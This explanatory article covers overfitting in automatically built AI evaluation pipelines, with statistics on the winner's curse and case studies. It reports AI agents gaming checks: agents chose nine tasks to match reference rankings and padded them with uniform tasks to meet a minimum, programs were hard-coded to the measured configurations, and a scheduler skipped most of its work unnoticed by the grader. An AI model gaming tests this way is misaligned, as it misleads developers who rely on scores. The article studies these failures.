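# Overfitting in Automatically Built AI Evaluations, and What Tests on Held-Out Models Show

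## What an automatically built evaluation pipeline is fitted to

An AI evaluation is a procedure that scores an AI model's behaviour. Developers use the scores to compare models, follow a model through its training, and check it before release. Good evaluations are expensive. People have to write the tasks and decide what counts as a correct answer, and when each task takes an AI agent hours, one run can cost tens of thousands of dollars (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *EVALBUILDER*). Some researchers therefore use software to search for a cheaper substitute. A program or an AI agent tries many versions of an evaluation and keeps the one whose scores for a few well-known models come closest to results that people already trust.

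The winning version may suit only those few models. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that an improvement on the cases that guided the fitting does not appear on new cases of the same kind. In machine learning, the term usually describes a model that overfits its training data, but here the test overfits the models.

### The parts of a pipeline

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. That is too narrow for the present purpose, because a score also depends on things that belong to neither. An evaluation pipeline is everything that turns a model into a score, and it has five parts:

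- the tasks, which are the questions or assignments themselves;
- the prompts, meaning the wording, instructions and examples that accompany a task;
- the running software (often called a harness), which sends the prompts, supplies tools, limits time and length, retries failed calls and saves some portion of the output as the answer;
- the grader, which may be an exact comparison, a set of program tests, or a judge model, that is, a language model that marks answers against a rubric;
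- the combining rule, which turns the marks on single answers into one number per model, for example by a weighted average.

A search can edit any of these, but some changes take more computation than others. Changing the tasks, prompts or software settings requires new answers from every model. The software can apply a new grader or combining rule to saved answers, so a search can try a great many graders and rules. The software that runs the models also affects scores, which is easy to overlook. A longer output limit, for instance, may raise the score of a model whose answers were being cut off and change nothing for the rest. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a public leaderboard whose operator runs every model with the same software, so the scores are comparable.

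### The search loop

In outline the search runs as follows.

1. The construction agent (the AI agent that writes and revises the pipeline), or a simpler optimiser in its place, proposes a change: a harder task, a stricter rubric, a different weight.
2. The calibration models, which are the known models that guide the search, answer the tasks. If the change affects only the grader or the combining rule, the software reuses their saved answers.
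3. The grader marks the answers, and the combining rule gives each model a score.
4. The software compares these scores with the reference scores, the trusted results that the pipeline should reproduce, and computes a measure of agreement.
5. If agreement has risen, the change stays. If not, the optimiser goes back to the earlier version.
6. The cycle repeats until time or money runs out. Then the pipeline is frozen.

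The loop searches for the pipeline whose scores s(m) agree best with the reference scores r(m) across the calibration models m. The pipeline's users want that agreement to hold for other models, often ones not yet trained, but no step in the loop measures this. The target need not be agreement with a reference. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same cycle of proposal and feedback, but has a language model search for topics on which existing models score badly.

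How much a search may change varies widely. At the modest end, in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) only select a small share of a benchmark's existing questions, 5% in one set-up, and use regression to predict the full score from them. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrite a judge model's prompt to bring its marks closer to human annotators' marks. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a weighted sum of automatic metrics to human ratings. In EvalBuilder, an agent writes a whole benchmark, including the tasks and the grader, with access to the reference results of seven known models.

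### The calibration set

The calibration set is everything the search may use to build or tune a pipeline: the models, their answers, the tasks, and the reference scores or labels. Held-out models are those whose answers and reference scores play no part in building, tuning or choosing the pipeline. If a model's results are used to choose between two finished pipelines, that model belongs to the calibration set, even if it was first run at the very end.

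The reference can also be an observed outcome instead of a human judgement or a costly benchmark. *AutoRefine* (2026) tunes a judge of code changes to match what later happened in the software workflow, and treats that outcome as a noisy label. A search will fit the noise in such labels as well as the signal.

"Calibration" has another, older meaning that concerns probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this meaning to judge models using the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the judge's verdicts into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of verdicts that match human ones, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. But a pipeline can be fitted closely to its calibration set without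 using probabilities at all. The relevant sense here is the one in *ObjexMT* (2025), a study of judge models that used 300 human-labelled items to choose a cut-off for the judge's similarity scores and then kept it fixed. The best cut-off was 0.66, with an F1 score (a balance of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.891. That score was measured on the same 300 items used to choose the cut-off, so it is a calibration result, not a test result.

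### AutoMetrics: fitting a combination to human ratings

AutoMetrics is a good example of what fitting does because its mathematics is short. The user supplies a task description and some rated outputs, usually fewer than a hundred. A language model then writes 17 candidate metrics by default, most of them single criteria or rubrics for a judge model. AutoMetrics adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics and retrieves the 30 that seem most relevant to the task.

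AutoMetrics then fits a regression using partial least squares with a single component. Let X be the table of metric scores, with one row per output and one column per metric, each column rescaled to mean zero and unit variance, and let y be the human ratings. The method finds the unit-length weight vector w that maximises cov(Xw, y)². Each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings in that sample. AutoMetrics keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits the regression again, removes any generated metric whose coefficient is negative, and writes a report.

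A metric that happens to track the ratings in a small sample gets a large weight, whether or not it measures anything relevant. Ryan and colleagues saw signs of this on a travel-planning task with 37 training examples. Generated metrics alone reached a Kendall's τ of 0.433 with human ratings on development data, but adding existing metrics to the pool lowered it to 0.329. (Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.) They hypothesize that existing metrics are noisy predictors on unfamiliar tasks and correlate by chance. Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings, and the software now uses only generated metrics when it has fewer than that.

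The method did well on test data, though not uniformly. With Qwen3-32B as the judge model, it had the highest correlation on all five datasets among the methods compared using that model. On product descriptions, for example, its correlation was 0.382, against 0.272 for a plain judge. With GPT-4o-mini, its correlation on travel planning was −0.034, against 0.199 for the plain judge. These tests use further examples from the same datasets, so they measure performance on new outputs from a familiar task. Ryan and colleagues also report that metrics built with one judge model perform worse when another model runs them, which means the metrics are partly fitted to the judge.

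### Overfitting is not contamination

Overfitting is easy to confuse with contamination because both make a score misleading. A benchmark is contaminated for a model when the model has trained on the test questions or their answers, so its score overstates its ability. When an evaluation overfits, the pipeline has changed to suit particular models, and the models themselves are unchanged.

Contamination and overfitting therefore need different remedies. Newly written questions help against contamination, but an agent can write fifty questions that no model has seen and still select and grade them to reproduce the order of seven known models. An old benchmark may have leaked into every training corpus even if nobody tuned it to any model. Both faults can also occur together. If contamination has inflated some reference scores, a search fitted to those scores will reproduce the inflation.

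A study by Kochelka and colleagues separates contamination from overfitting. They tested whether language models stay faithful to facts supplied in the input. Because established benchmarks may appear in training data, they used local Czech and Slovak facts, along with altered and fictional versions of them. They then tuned the judge's prompt on 540 answers they had marked themselves, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, and set aside another 108 marked answers for a check. DeepSeek's agreement with the human marks was 0.555 on the tuning answers and 0.350 on the held-out answers, measured by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 went from 0.712 to 0.711, and neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol showed a comparable fall. Kochelka and colleagues interpret DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting. One judge and 108 answers are limited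 evidence, but the drop occurred in the one judge used for tuning, even though the held-out answers came from no new models.

### Three measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the pipeline puts in the same order as the reference scores. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), a paper on judging machine translation, uses it because it directly measures what most users of a metric need to know, which of two systems is better. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that, apart from ties, it gives the same information as Kendall's τ, which equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.

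Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and correlates the two lists of ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Mean absolute error is the average distance between pipeline score and reference score, and it doesn't measure whether the models are ranked correctly.

Take four invented models.

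| Model | Reference score | Pipeline score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Four models make six pairs, and the pipeline orders all six correctly, so pairwise accuracy is 6/6 = 1. Every rank difference d is zero, so Spearman's correlation is also 1. The mean absolute error is (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.60)/4 = 0.375, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. These errors don't matter to someone who only wants to pick the best model, but someone who wants to know whether model D can do more than half of the tasks would wrongly conclude that it can, because the pipeline gives it 0.80 when its true score is 0.20.

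If the pipeline scores of B and C are swapped, pairwise accuracy falls to 5/6, or 0.83, and Spearman's correlation falls to 1 − 12/60 = 0.80, but the mean absolute error stays at 0.375. The error can also be small when the ranking is wrong. If the reference scores are 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 and the pipeline gives the same four numbers in reverse order, the mean absolute error is only 0.02, but every pair is ranked wrongly. A search that optimises one of these measures may therefore leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

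### Why the number of models matters

Each model contributes one point to such a comparison, made up of its pipeline score and its reference score. Using 1,000 tasks instead of 50 locates each point more precisely, but four models still give only four points. The six pairs of models are not six independent observations either, because each model appears in three of them.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested whether confidence intervals for a metric's correlation with human ratings hold for new systems and documents. They used three datasets of machine-written summaries with human ratings, covering 58, 16 and 25 summarisation systems. In each of 1,000 trials, they split systems and documents at random into halves, computed a 95% confidence interval for the correlation on one half, and checked whether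 it contained the correlation on the other half. Intervals that allowed only for the choice of documents contained the new system-level correlation in 58%, 70% and 68% of trials, instead of the expected 95%. Intervals that allowed for the choice of both systems and documents contained it in 82%, 98% and 94%. More of the uncertainty came from the systems than from the documents. For ROUGE-2, a standard metric that counts shared word pairs, the interval on the 16-system dataset ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly.

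More tasks help somewhat. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) obtained narrower intervals by scoring each system on the entire test set instead of only the part that humans had judged. Where agreement is very strong, about two dozen models may be enough. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares reduced retrieval benchmarks with the full ones on 18 to 24 models, and its 95% intervals for Spearman's correlation have lower bounds between 0.88 and 0.92.

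The number of models tested can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The leaderboard in Zhu's study lists the same base model several times if it runs at several levels of reasoning effort, and these entries are hardly independent. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of its twelve benchmarks is 0.79, even without any fitting. So a correlation of about 0.8 over a wide range of models may show only that the pipeline measures general ability.

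The shortage is worse for methods that choose questions. A benchmark may have thousands of questions, but Bowyer and colleagues note that M known models give only M data points for judging how useful each one is. Their preferred selection method does best with 30 or 50 models and poorly with very few.

The rule has exceptions. When a search fits a judge to marks on single answers, as Kochelka and colleagues did, the number of marked answers matters too. Even then, repeating the same tasks adds less than it seems to. In one AutoMetrics experiment, an airline-service agent attempted 25 tasks eight times each, producing 200 records. Ryan and colleagues still warned that metrics fitted to those records would probably pick up peculiarities of the 25 tasks.

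Using few models also makes pairwise accuracy coarse. N models form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take at most N(N − 1)/2 + 1 values. Thompson and colleagues examined 21 translation metrics on 14 systems, where 92 values were possible in principle, and found only 11 distinct results, including a five-way tie. Seven calibration models allow at most 22 values, so a search that tries 300 versions of a pipeline must produce many ties, and pairwise accuracy on those seven models cannot distinguish between the tied versions.

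## How search raises calibration scores without improving the measurement

A search that tries hundreds of pipelines on seven models keeps the one that agrees best with the reference. Some of that agreement may be luck, because one of so many candidates is likely to match the reference by chance. The pipeline may also be specialised, meaning that it relies on a pattern that holds among the seven models but not among models in general. Measuring the same seven models more carefully reduces the luck but not the specialisation.

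### The winner's curse

Write the calibration score of candidate pipeline k as

x_k = q_k + e_k

Here q_k is the pipeline's true quality, the score it would get across all the models it is meant for. The error e_k comes from which models, tasks and answers happen to be in the calibration set. For a pipeline chosen in advance, the error is zero on average. But the search picks the candidate with the highest x_k, and a positive error makes a candidate more likely to be picked. The winner's expected error is therefore above zero, so its score overstates its quality on average, an effect known as the winner's curse.

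In the simplest case, all K candidates are equally good, and the one with the largest error wins. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected overstatement is σκ_K, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ_K is 1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16 and about 2.51 for K = 100. Doubling σ doubles the overstatement, and going from 4 candidates to 100 multiplies it by about 2.4.

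Candidates usually differ in quality, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyzes this case for normal distributions. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates. If errors are independent, the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's true quality by √(s² + σ²)·κ_K on average. A share s²/(s² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With 16 candidates and both s and σ equal to 5 points, the winner appears to lead by 12.5 points, and half of that lead is real. If the candidates are nearly identical, with s only 1 point and σ still 5, the winner appears to lead by 9 points, but its real lead is about a third of a point.

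Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. In a pre-registered study, the final score on a selection set of 16 questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions on the question-classification task, though not on the mathematics task. So noise can inflate the reported score and also lead the search to pass over a better instruction.

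Established prompt optimisers have the same problem. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, which revises prompts after examining failures, with 16 validation questions about banking. The validation score rose by 18.8 points, but held-out accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

The winner's curse also affects leaderboards, where the candidates are models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resample a benchmark's tasks and rerank the models to estimate how far the top score overstates the leader's ability. Their estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. The estimate is 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, and seven of the 13 increases in its top score in 2025 were smaller than that. To test their correction for this overstatement, they ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the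 average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

In their analysis, the overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks halves it. But in an evaluation pipeline, adding tasks does not reduce the error from having only seven models.

### One hundred worthless pipelines

Seven models form 21 pairs and can be ranked in 7! = 5,040 orders. Of these orders, 27 agree with the reference order on at least 19 of the 21 pairs. A worthless pipeline that ranks the models at random, with every order equally likely, would therefore reach that pairwise accuracy about 0.5% of the time.

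It can reverse at most two pairs. One order reverses no pair, six orders reverse one and 20 reverse two, which makes 27. The chance for a single worthless pipeline is 27/5,040, or about 0.54%. Among 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one reaches 19/21 is

1 − (1 − 27/5,040)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42

So a search over worthless pipelines has a 42% chance of finding one with a pairwise accuracy of 0.90 or better. With 300 pipelines, the chance is 80%. On pairs of new models, the winning pipeline would rank them correctly half the time on average.

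With ten models instead of seven, the chance that at least one of 100 worthless pipelines reaches 90% agreement falls to 1.8%. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 90% agreement requires at least 41 pairs to match, and only 649 of the 3,628,800 possible orders achieve that. Seven is still a realistic number. In EvalBuilder, Zhu and colleagues use seven models for calibration and keep three more out of construction.

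The 42% is calculated for a simple case and is not an estimate for any actual system. Real candidates are rarely worthless, since almost any sensible test ranks a very strong model above a very weak one. They are also rarely independent. A hundred versions of one rubric make many of the same mistakes, so there are fewer chances for one of them to score well by luck than there would be with a hundred unrelated pipelines.

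### Adaptive search

The calculation also assumes that all the pipelines exist before anyone sees a score. But a construction agent writes each revision after seeing earlier scores, so later candidates depend on the errors in those scores, and small chance gains can accumulate over successive revisions.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. There are 12 equally common kinds of test case and a sample of 48 cases, in which some kinds appear more often than others by chance. The search arranges the kinds in six pairs and uses one better-or-worse comparison per pair to identify the kind that is more common in the sample. It then builds a program that scores 100 on that kind and 0 on the other. The program's true average is 50, the same as a program that scores 50 on everything, but in Gallego's simulation its measured average is about 14 points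 higher. Six comparisons are enough because the final program combines the chance advantage from all six pairs.

Gallego also gives an upper limit. Suppose a search receives k bits of feedback, where one bit is a single better-or-worse answer, and scores its candidates on N independent cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's score exceeds its true quality by more than

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

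where B is the range of possible scores. The reasoning is that k yes-or-no answers can lead the search to at most about 2ᵏ different candidates, and the limit has to cover them all. For K candidates fixed in advance, the same argument has ln K in place of (k + 1) ln 2. To keep the overstatement within a tenth of the range with 95% confidence, 100 fixed candidates need about 380 cases, while 100 rounds of adaptive search need about 3,650. If the search sees detailed scores instead of single bits, the requirement is far higher. These are worst-case guarantees, and an ordinary search may overfit much less.

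If the current version owes part of its score to luck, a new candidate must beat that lucky score on the same questions, which reduces how much each accepted change overstates the gain. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In their runs with 16 questions, changes accepted over a previously selected instruction overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, whereas their formula for fresh questions predicted 9.7. The inflation still accumulated, and after 11 to 20 rounds it was 13.6 points above that of the starting instruction. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for adaptive searches of this kind.

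A longer search is also more likely to find a fault in the grader. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three program-search methods 40 times each on several tasks. On a scheduling task, one method's expected best score rose from 4,766 with one run to 21,277 with 40. The top program scheduled one transaction out of every 100 and skipped the rest, and the grader never checked that the schedule was complete. Two of the 40 runs found this trick. The program would score just as well on new workloads, so its score is not luck in the sense of the winner's curse, and held-out tasks scored by the same grader would not expose the trick.

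### Specialisation

Suppose that, among seven calibration models, the stronger ones happen to write longer answers. A grader that rewards length will rank them correctly, even on new tasks and with fresh answers, because the link between length and strength is real for these models. But it will rank a strong model that writes short answers too low, because the pipeline has overfitted to its calibration models.

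The clearest evidence on specialisation comes from a related field, in which the search edits programs and the evaluation stays fixed. Gallego had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up programs for graphics processors on 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model proposed a new version, and the software kept it if it gave correct results and ran faster on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes. Nobody asked the models to exploit this test. After the search, Gallego ran the final program on one configuration that the search had not used.

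In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the configurations used in the search. Of these 53 improvements, 37 passed the held-out probe and 16 failed. An audit of the failures found four causes:

- Nine programs contained code tuned to the configurations in the search. For one cryptographic task, Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast route for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree that the search measured. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original at degree 2 but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration, which used degree 3.
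- Two programs gave wrong results on routes through the code that the search had never run. One of them had shown a 36-fold speed-up.
- Three programs used a strategy that suited the statistics of the test data. Gemini's method for distributing numbers among buckets gained a factor of 6.87 when the numbers were spread evenly, and 1.02 when a few buckets received most of them.
- Two programs met a hardware limit.

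A gain can fail to transfer because the held-out case leaves no room for improvement, as happened in the two hardware cases, neither of which involved gaming. A program's speed can be limited by the processor's arithmetic or by how fast memory delivers data. Gemini made the arithmetic in one transform faster, which gave a speed-up of 1.40, mostly at small input sizes. At the much larger held-out size, memory limited both the old and new programs, so faster arithmetic didn't help. In the other case, the original program already ran at 97% of the hardware's ceiling on the held-out configuration. Similarly, if an evaluation pipeline already orders every pair of held-out models correctly, a better pipeline cannot score higher on that test.

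Some of the 37 passes are doubtful too. Three task descriptions mistakenly included the held-out configuration, and four of the passing programs contained code written specifically for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure. One GPT-5.5 program had a held-out speed-up of 2.31 with the disclosure, while its counterpart had only 0.68 without it. But seven of nine runs passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without it, so the disclosure mattered for few of the results.

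The 30% failure rate is rough because it rests on one chip and one search for each pair of task and model. The causes are partly a matter of judgement. A language model assigned them, and a second model that couldn't see the first one's grades agreed in 15 of the 21 cases it examined. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because each speed was the median of repeated timings and several of the held-out losses were large. When Gallego reran the search on the task with the degree-2 route, the new program specialised in a different way. It had no such route, but it was again much faster in the search and again about 11% slower than the original on the held-out configuration.

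### Why the gap varies

The share of the gain lost on held-out cases ranges from almost none to all of it. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studies a judge made of three GPT-5.5 agents that debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. An optimiser rewrote the agents' prompts using 24 development examples. Two of the resulting versions tied at 16 correct answers out of 24, one more than the original. On 120 held-out examples, one version got 59.17% right and the other 50.83%, compared with 53.33% for the original, so one rewrite helped and the other apparently made the judge worse.

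A tie on 24 examples is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well, because at an accuracy of two-thirds the standard error of such a score is about 9.6 points, larger than the difference that appeared later. The held-out figures are also uncertain. The two versions were the best and worst of seven rewrites on the held-out set, so chance probably widened the gap between them. Repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points. The best version's gain is not statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons, although a second set of 120 examples showed a similar gain of 5 points.

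The gains from LACE, a system that searches for machine-learning programs, carried over to held-out data far better. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) tested LACE on 68 classification tasks, in which a program learns to predict a category from a table of data. In each run, a language model wrote 100 candidate programs, and LACE selected among them by accuracy on validation rows. Across 611 runs, the median gain from the first program to the final one was 3.21 points on the validation rows and 2.95 on the held-out test rows. The final program beat the first on held-out rows in 586 of the 611 runs.

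The table compares these results with one from Hu and Tang, who also started their search from an already competent instruction. Gains are in percentage points.

| Search | Cases used for selection | Gain on those cases | Gain on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debating judge, better rewrite | 24 examples | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Debating judge, worse rewrite | 24 examples | 4.2 | −2.5 |
| Competent instruction, question classification | 16 questions | 12.5 | −2.2 |
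| Competent instruction, question classification | 256 questions | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| LACE, median run | validation rows from ten folds | 3.21 | 2.95 |

The number of cases behind each score probably explains more of the pattern than the number of candidates. LACE averages each score over ten validation sets, one for each fold (division of the table), and each set is a fifth of that fold's training data. For a table of 1,000 rows, that means ten sets of about 180 rows, so the scores are much less noisy than scores from 24 examples. LACE also tried 100 candidates per run and lost little, so the number of candidates does not explain the pattern.

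The effect of search also depends on how much room the starting point leaves for real improvement. LACE starts from a program that the language model wrote without feedback, and such programs are often easy to improve. When Hu and Tang started from a one-sentence instruction, a newer Qwen model gained 37 to 39 held-out points on question classification, whatever the size of the selection set. When they started from a competent instruction, only 5% of the model's rewrites were real improvements. By the formula above, having so few better candidates made the selection depend more on luck.

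The LACE comparison may also make the search look somewhat better than it is. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, each row is a test row in one fold and a training row in the other nine. The search never used a fold's test rows while working on that fold, but most of those rows probably served as validation rows in some other fold and so helped to choose the program. The loss might be larger on entirely new rows.

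Finally, LACE and Gallego hold out different kinds of cases. LACE's test rows come from the same table as its validation rows, so a program that works only on that table still passes, which is fine if its user cares only about that table. Gallego's probes change the configuration, and a specialised program fails them. For an evaluation pipeline, testing the calibration models on new tasks is like LACE's test, while testing new models is like Gallego's. A pipeline that passes on new tasks can therefore still misjudge the next model.

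## Agents that build benchmarks: fit to saved answers and to known models

In EvalBuilder, an agent writes both the tasks and the grader, so the search covers almost the whole pipeline. Zhu and colleagues ran this search ten times and, after each run, collected fresh answers from the seven calibration models and three held-out models. Several of the finished benchmarks had agreed closely with the reference on saved answers, but on fresh answers they ranked even the calibration models little better than chance.

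### What the agent receives and what it may change

The two reference benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. Five construction agents each made one run on each benchmark: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The calibration models were MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The held-out models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

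The agent starts with the calibration models' overall reference scores and records of how those models worked on the reference tasks. It has 16 hours to write roughly 50 new tasks and a grader. The grader is a Python program that scores each answer from 0 to 1 and may call a judge model. A model's benchmark score is its average score over the tasks.

After each round, fixed software compares these averages with the reference scores. It reports the ranking agreement, the bias (the average signed error) and the spread ratio (the standard deviation of the new scores divided by that of the reference scores). The agent then looks for model pairs in the wrong order, tasks on which all models score alike, and marks that seem unreliable. It then revises the tasks or the grader.

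The software accepts a version that has at least 40 tasks, a full set of answers for at least 80% of them, and scores that yield a Spearman correlation. It doesn't check that each task has a sensible scoring rule. The agents were warned in their instructions that the final test would include models they could not query. Nine of the ten runs ended with a submission, and one ran out of time. The software then ran the final prompts on all ten models again and scored the new answers with the submitted grader.

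### The results of the ten runs

The table shows pairwise accuracy. Its last column covers all pairs with at least one held-out model, and most of these pairs compare a held-out model with a calibration model. A dash means Zhu and colleagues report no figure.

| Reference benchmark | Construction agent | Calibration models, saved answers | Calibration models, fresh answers | Pairs with a held-out model, fresh answers |
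|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | – | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | – | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
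| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.4 | – | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Average of ten runs | | | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The saved-answer figure for GLM-5.2 comes from its fourth round, and the agent changed the scoring again after that. Terminal-Bench has 21 calibration pairs and 24 pairs with a held-out model. The fractions reported for SWE-bench Verified imply lower counts, 20 and 22, because the measure leaves out pairs with equal reference scores.

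Average accuracy was close to 0.5, the expected accuracy of a random ranking, both on fresh answers from the seven calibration models and on pairs with a held-out model. In five of the ten runs, accuracy was higher on the pairs with a held-out model. If the main fault were specialisation to the calibration models, we would expect high accuracy on their fresh answers and lower accuracy on pairs with a held-out model.

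Most of the loss in accuracy appears on fresh answers from the same models, before any held-out model is introduced. In the four runs with a saved-answer accuracy of 0.75 or more, the average was 0.84 on saved answers, 0.57 on fresh answers from the same models, and 0.54 on pairs with a held-out model. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Verified, the same three figures were 0.90, 0.55 and 0.32. More than half of that drop occurred on the familiar models, though someone who compared only the first and last figures would probably attribute all of it to the new ones.

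When seven models are ranked at random, pairwise accuracy averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16. In all ten runs, accuracy on fresh answers from the calibration models was within 1.3 standard deviations of 0.5, so no single run is clearly better than a random ranking. The average of the ten would be just over one standard error above 0.5 if the runs were independent, but they aren't quite independent, because they all rank the same models. A benchmark this close to chance on familiar models has little accuracy left to lose on new ones, so these runs can't show how much a good benchmark would lose.

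In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's run on Terminal-Bench, the number of correct pairs rose instead, from 6 out of 21 on saved answers to 12 on fresh ones. The agent hadn't changed the saved tasks or grader in about its last seven hours, so the rise came from the new answers. The benchmark's spread ratio was only 0.12, and when all the models have nearly the same score, small changes in their answers can reorder them. Six of the ten benchmarks had a spread ratio below 0.5. On such benchmarks, the winner's curse can easily inflate the agreement on saved answers, and fresh answers remove that inflation.

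### Fitting the saved answers

Saved and fresh answers differ partly by chance and partly because of how an agent collects answers. The clearest case is GPT-5.4's run on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent's scripts joined each model's thinking text to its final answer. When the agent asked a model again, its script kept the new answer only if it was at least as long as the old one. Some saved answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash were incomplete, and one broke off in the middle of a conditional expression.

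Zhu and colleagues collected the fresh answers under different rules from the saved ones. They used only complete final text, allowed longer outputs, and retried failed or truncated calls regardless of score or length. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average then rose towards the other models' averages, and much of the separation between the models disappeared. Gemini 3.5 Flash had ranked low on the saved benchmark partly because a script had cut off its answers. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on fresh answers to both the changed collection rules and random variation.

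GLM-5.2 fitted its grader to saved answers by adjusting weights. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader combined three signals: program tests, a judge model's verdict on whether the code works, and structural checks of the code and explanation. In its third round, the agent tried seven sets of weights against the seven reference scores. The worst set ordered 12 of the 20 pairs correctly, four sets ordered 14, and the best two ordered 15. Of those two, the agent chose the one with the higher Pearson correlation, which used weights of 55%, 20% and 25%.

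The agent next added a second judge and averaged the two verdicts. It had good reason to, because the first judge had given full marks to an answer that failed the program tests. It then tried eight more sets of weights and settled on 45%, 30% and 25%. Accuracy on saved answers stayed at 15 of 20 pairs, and the Pearson correlation rose from 0.577 to 0.604. The submitted benchmark ordered 11 of 20 pairs correctly on fresh answers, but the agent had revised the scoring again in later rounds, so that result can't be attributed to the weights alone.

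### Nine tasks chosen for their score pattern

DeepSeek-V4-Flash fitted its choice of tasks to the calibration models. The first version of its benchmark for SWE-bench Verified had 60 tasks and a pairwise accuracy of 0.60 on saved answers. Every calibration model got full marks on many of the programming tasks, so those tasks didn't separate the models. The agent then collected a larger pool and picked nine tasks on which the models' scores followed the reference order.

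The software rejected this version for having too few tasks. The agent then added 31 tasks on which, by its own account, all seven models scored the same. Such tasks add the same amount to every model's total, so only the original nine affect the ranking. The padded benchmark met the minimum of 40 tasks and reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.90 and a Spearman correlation of about 0.97.

A search over subsets of tasks can easily find one that ranks the models in the reference order. Even a pool of 60 tasks contains almost 15 billion sets of nine, while seven models have only 5,040 possible orders. A set that reproduces the reference order may contain nine good tasks, or nine tasks whose chance errors combine to produce that order. In the next round, the agent identified the small core as a weakness and tried broader sets, but it kept the small core because the broader sets lowered agreement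 on the saved answers.

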